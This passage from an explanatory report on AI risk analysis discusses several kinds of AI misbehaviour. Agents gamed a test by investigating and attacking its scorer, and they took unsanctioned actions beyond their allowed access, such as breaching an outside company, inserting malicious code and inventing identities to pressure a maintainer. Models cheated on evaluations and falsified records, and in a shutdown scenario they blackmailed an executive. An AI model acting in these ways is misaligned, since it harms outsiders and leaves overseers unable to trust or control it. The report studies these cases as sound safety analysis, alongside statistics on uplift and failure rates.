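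METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the new message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The 700 were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but of the 533 active on the board as the attack grew, over 90 per cent quickly joined.

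#### What the agents were trying to do

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work. In July, the usual explanation was that the agents wanted the answers to the test, which Fortune (2026) reported they were looking for in Hugging Face's datasets. METR based its conclusion partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. AI tools labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, the tools chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

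METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it says the two motives are often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. Both accounts describe the agents as trying to pass the test by illegitimate means. They differ on the motive, which matters for prevention because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that is trying to learn how the scorer works. "Motive" here means a purpose that appears in an agent's written reasoning, which may not fully show what caused its behaviour.

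#### Which conditions contributed

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. The evidence is strongest for the role of the impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700). The agents did not choose their tasks, so this difference is unlikely to have arisen because the agents most inclined to cheat picked the hard ones. The first message on the board that formed in May also came from an agent that could not reach a file it needed.

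The effects of difficulty and persistence are harder to separate. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, but an agent with an impossible task also has more reason to use up its budget. METR found that the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after a message from one of them reported a first success. METR also judged that the group reached milestones a single agent probably could not have reached.

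METR's findings suggest that the attack also depended on a false assumption. The agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and reasoned that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version made no such check. According to METR, the agents already had answers that would have earned full marks, so without this assumption they would have had little reason to investigate the scorer, and the attack might never have happened. An engineer working through the parts of the test would be unlikely to list a check that did not exist. STPA is more likely to reveal the false assumption, because the analyst examines what each controller assumes about the situation.

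Training probably also contributed. OpenAI found that some training tasks had rewarded models for probing their surroundings when the expected tools did not work, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. OpenAI's timeline also casts doubt on the word "rare", because agents had improvised message boards and reached the internet in May, and had taken control of an internal service in June. The combination of factors that led to the Hugging Face incident may have been unusual, but most of them had appeared together before.

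#### What remains uncertain

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so it relied on AI agents to read them. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misrepresented some of the evidence. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, though the only cases METR found were small, obvious tests. METR believes it had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. These limits affect the count of participants less than the findings about motives, which depend on interpreting the text.

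Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on July 12. METR does not know why, so nobody can say how far the attack would have gone. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it stands by its conclusions.

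OpenAI had restricted access to the research model, so METR could not run it to repeat the event with one condition changed. The Decoder reports that METR says a thorough investigation would need this kind of access, along with full transcripts and staff interviews. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Until someone does that, training remains a plausible cause supported only by a correlation.

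### Classifying failures from many runs

A single incident cannot show which failures are typical. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 recorded runs of seven systems in which several AI agents work together on programming, mathematics and general tasks. They counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its task. Six experts first read 150 of the runs without a fixed list of failures, and the researchers used these readings to define 14 failure modes in three categories.

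| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent does not recognise when the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information that another needs |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | An agent ends the work too early |

Such shares mean little if two readers would label the same run differently. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

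κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 runs, and after discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions between rounds. A language model then labelled the full collection. It agreed with human experts on 94 per cent of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. The kappa is lower because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so two readers who usually answer "absent" will often agree by chance. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 74 per cent. The model also missed 23 per cent of the failures that the experts had marked, so small differences between the shares are not very reliable.

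The shares also depend on which systems the researchers chose. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) compares three systems, and dividing a task badly accounted for 34 per cent of failures in one and none in the other two. Some failure modes cannot occur in certain designs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that a few of Cemri's categories, such as a lost conversation history, require a shared process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

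Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failures in agentic systems came from its AI red team, staff who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse. Its entries include attackers planting false information in an agent's memory or impersonating another agent. Cemri and colleagues' runs had no attackers, so their categories don't cover these attacks. Microsoft's list does not come from a sample of runs, so it cannot give the share of failures of each type. An analyst would use it to look for pathways they had missed, and use Cemri and colleagues' data to see which ones are common in systems of a similar design.

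Neither approach would have given much warning of the Hugging Face incident. Cemri's second category mostly describes agents that fail to cooperate, such as by ignoring one another or not asking for clarification. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents cooperated quite well on something they were not supposed to do. The closest label for the attack is probably "disobey task specification", which also covers writing a program with the wrong features.

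A newer study, *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), covers a broader range of failures. It gathered 397 from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers report and fix faults. About two-thirds belonged to types with no counterpart in Cemri's list, including many faults in outside tools and infrastructure. Pairs of human annotators labelled 230 failures with kappas between 0.61 and 0.79, lower than Cemri's figure, but they had 65 types to choose from.

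### Varying one suspected cause

A classification records what went wrong in each run, but it takes an experiment to show that a particular condition caused it. Cemri and colleagues ran an experiment on ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. An agent in a junior role had been ending discussions without the agreement of the agent playing chief executive. When the researchers gave the chief executive the final say, task success rose by 9.4 per cent. Other researchers cause failures deliberately. AEGIS, described in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), inserts known errors into runs, so the cause is certain from the start.

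OpenAI ran a similar test after the Hugging Face incident. It measured how often models compromised infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym, first with the simple instructions it uses for research models and then with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the public-product set-up. This is good evidence that the set-up mattered, but the test changed the instructions and the software together, so it does not show which made the difference. A hundredfold fall in the rate for each agent also would not necessarily make another attack a hundred times less likely, because among tens of thousands of agents, a few might still find a way to communicate and others might follow them.

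OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim covers only detection, and staff let the run continue after receiving an alert on June 27.

#### The agentic misalignment study

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (2025) tested whether models would harm the organisation that deployed them. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

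The researchers separately varied two suspected causes: a threat to replace the model, and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans. Either one alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models, and blackmail almost disappeared when both were absent. This comparison is more informative than the 96 per cent figure because it shows that the models were responding to particular features of the scenario, not blackmailing people indiscriminately.

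In another comparison, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers did not assign these beliefs but sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written. Something else about a run could have influenced both the statement and the blackmail. The difference might instead mean that tests understate how badly models would behave in real use.

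#### The criticism and the reply

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and credited the animals with human abilities on weak evidence. They see similar habits in AI research, including contrived scenarios, too few control conditions, and the use of words such as "wants" and "intends" without a theory of what they mean for a language model. On this view, when a model resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario, the result reflects the choices of the people who wrote the scenario as much as it reflects the model.

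Defenders of such experiments usually call them existence proofs. One run in which a model blackmails someone without being told to refutes the claim that it never would, but it does not show how often this happens. The 96 per cent is the probability of blackmail within the scenario, and the harm also depends on how often a model with access to email would learn of both its replacement and a damaging secret. If that happened in one deployment in a million, such blackmail would occur no more often than that, even if the model always resorted to it. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial and said that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

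The complaint about missing controls applies less to Anthropic's study than to many others, because the study removed the suspected causes of the behaviour and it largely stopped. The complaint about contrived scenarios is more serious. The Hugging Face incident partly addresses it, since nobody designed ExploitGym to tempt agents into attacking another company, yet hundreds of them did so, often acknowledging in their reasoning that this was out of bounds. But they were trying to pass a test, and important safeguards were missing. The incident is strong evidence that agents will cross boundaries to complete a task, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would blackmail somebody to avoid being replaced.

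### What incident databases can show

The best-known incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's collection, draw largely on news reports. Analysts can search them for failures missing from their list of pathways, or for evidence that a harm assumed to be hypothetical has already occurred. Several similar entries from unconnected organisations suggest that the cause is not specific to one of them.

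Entries in public incident databases are only as accurate and complete as the first accounts of an event. Someone who recorded the Hugging Face breach on July 16 could not have named the developer. An entry from later that month would probably have given the search for answers as the motive, but METR reached a different conclusion in August. The near misses of May and June would not have appeared, because the public did not yet know about them. These databases therefore tend to leave out near misses, like an investigator who studies only the injured patients.

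Li and colleagues show that the source of reports can strongly affect which failures appear in them. Failures in research papers mostly involved planning, reasoning and knowledge, while those on GitHub mostly involved carrying out actions, tool use and infrastructure. They warn that this may reflect what each group notices and writes down, and they do not treat it as a difference in how common the failures are. News coverage is also selective. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to make the news than one that gives a thousand people slightly wrong doses.

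Databases also lack exposure data, which would show how much each system was used. Suppose a database holds 12 reports of serious dosing errors for assistant A and 3 for assistant B, which makes A look four times as dangerous. If hospitals asked A 40 million questions and B only 2 million, there were 0.3 reports per million questions for A and 1.5 for B, and B looks five times as dangerous. But if A's hospitals report one error in ten and B's report one in two, A made 120 errors and B made 6, so both made 3 errors per million questions. A database normally contains only the report counts, without the number of questions or the share of errors reported. For the same reasons, a yearly rise in entries could come from more dangerous systems, wider use or more attentive reporters.

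## Measuring whether AI makes a harmful step easier

Incident records sometimes show that an attacker or fraudster used AI, but they seldom show whether that person would have failed without it. Researchers call the improvement AI gives a person or group at one step of a pathway "uplift", and express it as a ratio or a difference. If 5 in 100 people complete a step with a search engine and 10 in 100 complete it when they also have an AI model, the uplift is a ratio of 2 or a difference of 5 percentage points.

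The more people already complete a step without AI, the less AI can multiply the success rate. AI could multiply a 5 per cent success rate by up to 20, but a 90 per cent rate by only about 1.1. So it makes sense to measure uplift first at the steps where most people now fail.

### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can usually score. A developer can run a benchmark on every new model within hours. But most benchmarks involve no human user and no comparison with what people could do without the model, so they measure the model's ability, and the analyst has to infer the uplift.

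A realistic simulation tests the model on a whole sequence of steps in an imitation of the real setting, such as a company network built for the test. Single runs can be cheap. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most of the effort goes into building the setting, and the results are informative only to the extent that it resembles the real one.

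In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without the model. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in their access to it, so the trial measures uplift directly. But trials are slow. The largest public laboratory trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time. It ended in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later, after developers had released newer models.

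### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For that trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All participants received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so that blocked requests would not mask what the models could do.

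For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of a core sequence of three tasks as their main outcome.

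Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. The difference on this task was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but people choose whether to keep attending, so these smaller groups are no longer fully random.

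Because there were so few completions, the researchers afterwards pooled the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group did better on 21. This is less striking than it sounds, because the 22 comparisons are far from independent. Anyone who dropped out early in a task was also counted as failing every later step in it.

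The same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would wrongly suggest that AI makes the sequence 2.9 times as likely to succeed. One likely reason the model's estimate is lower is that the AI group did slightly worse at finishing one of the three tasks.

### What the null result rules out

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. For two groups of *n* people with true success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, an approximate formula is:

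n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.645 for the usual 5 per cent threshold when researchers test only for an improvement, as Hong and colleagues did. The value of z₂ depends on the power, and is 0.84 for the conventional 80 per cent. The first factor is then about 6.18. Take the internet group's 6.6 per cent as *p₁* and try 20 per cent for *p₂*:

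n = 6.18 × (0.062 + 0.160) / 0.134² ≈ 76

The trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other, so the smallest improvement it could reliably detect was a tripling of the success rate, from 6.6 to about 20 per cent. The researchers similarly calculated that the trial had 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12 per cent, and 73 per cent power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would raise it to about 17 per cent.

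The researchers had planned for a much more sensitive trial, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. They had predicted that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the sequence, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large nine times in ten.

The null result is therefore good evidence against a tripling but weak evidence against a doubling, which a trial of this size would miss about six times in ten. By the same formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably, and about 1,300 in each to detect a 1.4-fold increase. This trial alone doesn't justify entering "no uplift" in a risk model. If 10 attempts a year would succeed without AI (an invented figure), the confidence interval is consistent with anything from about 2 to 26 successes a year with AI.

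### Answers on a screen and work at a bench

The measured benefit is larger in tests done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of such biology tasks. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers also had results on four of the sets from experts using only the internet, and the novices with models outperformed those experts on three.

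The two ratios are compatible because 4.16 is for correct answers and 1.42 is for finished laboratory work. Together they suggest that a good answer removes only part of the difficulty. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and a novice is unlikely to notice such an error. Anyone with only a benchmark score has to ask experts what it means in practice, and these two studies show how far wrong the experts could be.

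Showing that AI helps non-experts succeed at a task requires a comparison group without AI, because some of them might have succeeded anyway. In Hong and colleagues' trial, five people completed the core sequence with only the internet. The same kind of comparison is needed to support the British government's December 2025 announcement that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

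Both studies may also understate how much the models could help. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not making full use of them. In the laboratory study, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. More skilled users might have gained more. But the participants who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone doesn't seem to help.

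### Persuasion, where researchers measured behaviour

Persuasion is a step in many pathways, including fraud and political manipulation, and it is far easier to study than laboratory work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

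Most of the human persuaders could win up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Effects in the table are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
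| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, much smaller than any in the laboratory trial. This is because a conversation takes only about 14 minutes and every participant provides a score, while eight weeks in the laboratory produced nine successes in total.

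A change on a rating scale does not necessarily mean a change in behaviour. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

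The uplift depends on the baseline. A campaign that would otherwise have hired canvassers gains 14.7 pence per conversation by using the AI. A campaign that could not have afforded canvassers, and so would have contacted nobody, gains the full 21.3 pence. The same distinction applies between a fraudster who used to employ people to write messages and one who used to work alone.

The researchers also tested a possible cause of AI's advantage. When they made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, AI's lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that claims don't have to be accurate to persuade.

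Most of the effect faded within five to ten months. Among participants who replied when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. An estimate of harm therefore needs to specify when the target acts. A fraudster needs the victim to pay only once, perhaps within the hour, but a campaign that talks to voters in spring needs the effect to last until autumn.

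These experiments measured real behaviour, but the stakes were tiny, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is not a harm. The participants were volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, while a fraudster must first get the target to reply. The 14.7 pence is evidence about what happens once a conversation has begun, so the analyst still needs separate estimates for the steps before and after it.

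### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulations to study hacking. One of them, "The Last Ones", is an imitation company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

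The models started with access to the networks, which had no defenders, and they weren't penalized for setting off alarms. A completed simulation is direct evidence of danger to a small company whose network is about as poorly defended, because the simulation leaves out little that would have protected the company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

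Security staff matter here, as clinicians did in the hospital example. If a company's staff stop nine attacks in ten, a model that always succeeds in an undefended simulation would succeed against that company only one time in ten.

AISI therefore built harder simulations. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

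This is much stronger evidence than the April result, but Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences. The network ran automatic protection on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off the models' own safeguards. It had also turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

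GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows that it can reliably break into this network, but more runs on the same network would add little to what anyone knows about others. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

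*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. On short tests of single skills, the model scored 100 per cent for simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 per cent for evading detection, up from 51 per cent. If that pattern holds in real attacks, the newer model improves most on the older one when targets are not monitored. The contrast with AISI's finding also shows that "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so readers need to know which defences each test included.

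AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but a completed simulation is still some evidence of uplift. Someone with no hacking skills would almost never take over such a network alone, so for that person nearly all of the model's success is uplift. A state with its own experts could probably take over the network without the model, so the model would mainly save it time and money.

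### Why a measurement can mislead

A model may fail a test because the testers gave it too little computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models in two simulations, found that performance kept rising as the models were allowed more computing, with no sign of a limit. A failure therefore often shows only that the model could not do the task with the computing it was given. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers need to check how a model reached its answer before they count a success.

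Tests can also become too easy. AISI limits each attempt at its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens, compared with the 100 million it allows in simulations. AISI explains that without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. Once several models score close to 100 per cent, the test no longer shows which is more dangerous, and an analyst who relied on it would conclude that the next model adds no risk. Replacing a test takes time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

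Trials go out of date even faster than tests because repeating one is expensive. Most of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial were available in June 2025, and the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the newest systems. No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The comparison group is also becoming less typical of how people use the internet. To keep AI away from that group, the researchers had to block the AI summaries that now appear in search results, and fewer and fewer people search without them. A comparison with AI-free searching still measures what AI as a whole contributes, but the baseline for a new release is the models already in use, as it was for the hospital's upgrade.

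Participants may also differ from the people who would cause the harm. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers a fully equipped laboratory but did not let them study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. A real group might choose its most able members, work together and continue for a year, which would raise its chance of success with or without AI. It would also have to obtain the equipment and materials and avoid attracting attention, and the trial did not test whether AI helps with any of that. Randomisation makes the comparison between the volunteers fair, but AI's effect on a determined group could still be larger or smaller.

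## Estimating failure rates from tests and real use

A risk model needs a frequency for each step of the pathway, and the most direct way to get one is to count how often the step happens. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. If the hospital assistant gives 3 dangerous answers out of 6,000 in a test, the observed rate is 1 in 2,000. The analyst then has to work out how far the true rate could be from the observed one, and whether the test rate also holds on the wards.

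In a failure rate, the failures and the exposure they are divided by must cover the same activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides driverless-car incidents in a public database by miles driven and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, which looks similar to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. But the miles come from California alone, while the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software anomalies that a human driver would never report to the police. The researchers therefore urge caution with the comparison.

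### Ten runs out of 122

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a hacking test through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been comparing two simulated computer networks, and seven models had made 122 runs on them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

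The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2 per cent. A common way to put a 95 per cent interval around a proportion *p* from *n* trials is Wilson's formula, with z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 out of 122, the interval runs from 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. If AISI repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

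The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but these were not. One agent left public messages, accounts and files on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Ten linked failures give less information than ten independent ones, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

The 8 per cent also averages over very different models. AISI traced two of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Claude Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten runs.

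| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

None of these rates applies outside the test. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The interval covers only chance variation between runs under the same conditions, so it doesn't show how the rate would change in those settings.

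### When a test finds no failures

An observed rate of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

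After *n* independent trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It relies on ln(1 − *p*) being very close to −*p*, which is true when *p* is small.

The hospitals need 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 clean answers to support the claim that the hospital assistant gives a dangerous answer less than once in 2,000. Even with that result, the assistant could still give almost 500 dangerous answers a year, which would lead to almost 10 serious harms at the rate in the worked example. The hospitals would need 60,000 clean answers to support a claim of less than one serious harm a year. At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist would take 2,000 hours to check them.

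A good assistant can easily fail such a test. If its true rate were 1 in 4,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of giving 6,000 answers without a dangerous one. After a single failure the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the hospitals could still support the claim with about 9,500 answers in total, if no others were dangerous. But they should choose the length of the test in advance. If they extend it after each failure and stop as soon as the bound falls to the permitted rate, the bound no longer has its 95 per cent guarantee.

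The rule also assumes that the checkers notice every failure and that the trials are independent. If a pharmacist misses one dangerous answer in ten, the test needs about 6,700 answers instead of 6,000. Asking 60 questions in 100 different wordings each also produces 6,000 answers, but these provide much less evidence than answers to 6,000 different questions.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

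In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

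That is the most favourable case. If deaths occur and the company wants to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, it has to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 of them. At the human rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need an even longer test, because they take more miles to produce the same number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million trouble-free miles could be enough for injuries and crashes, which are far more common.

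*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like these use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for a run without failures. It is also a weak objection to the figure of 8.8 billion miles, because Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation only when the expected number of failures is above 30.

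Littlewood and Strigini had reached a more general conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered targets like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, an engineer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. They also asked what a person should believe after a clean test. Suppose that person starts with no opinion and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is:

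t / (t + s)

If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. That is far short of a billion hours.

Anyone who claims more than that must rely on other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered experience with similar programs, careful development, running several versions of a program side by side, and mathematical proof. Each gives some support, but they argued that none can justify confidence in failure rates that low. For example, separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so an engineer cannot multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they all fail together. A program might fail less than once in a billion hours, but testing could not establish that beforehand.

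The argument matters most for harms where a single failure would be a catastrophe. Checking 60,000 of the hospital assistant's answers is expensive but possible. But a developer cannot show, by running a system and waiting, that the yearly probability of an attack that kills thousands is below one in a million.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

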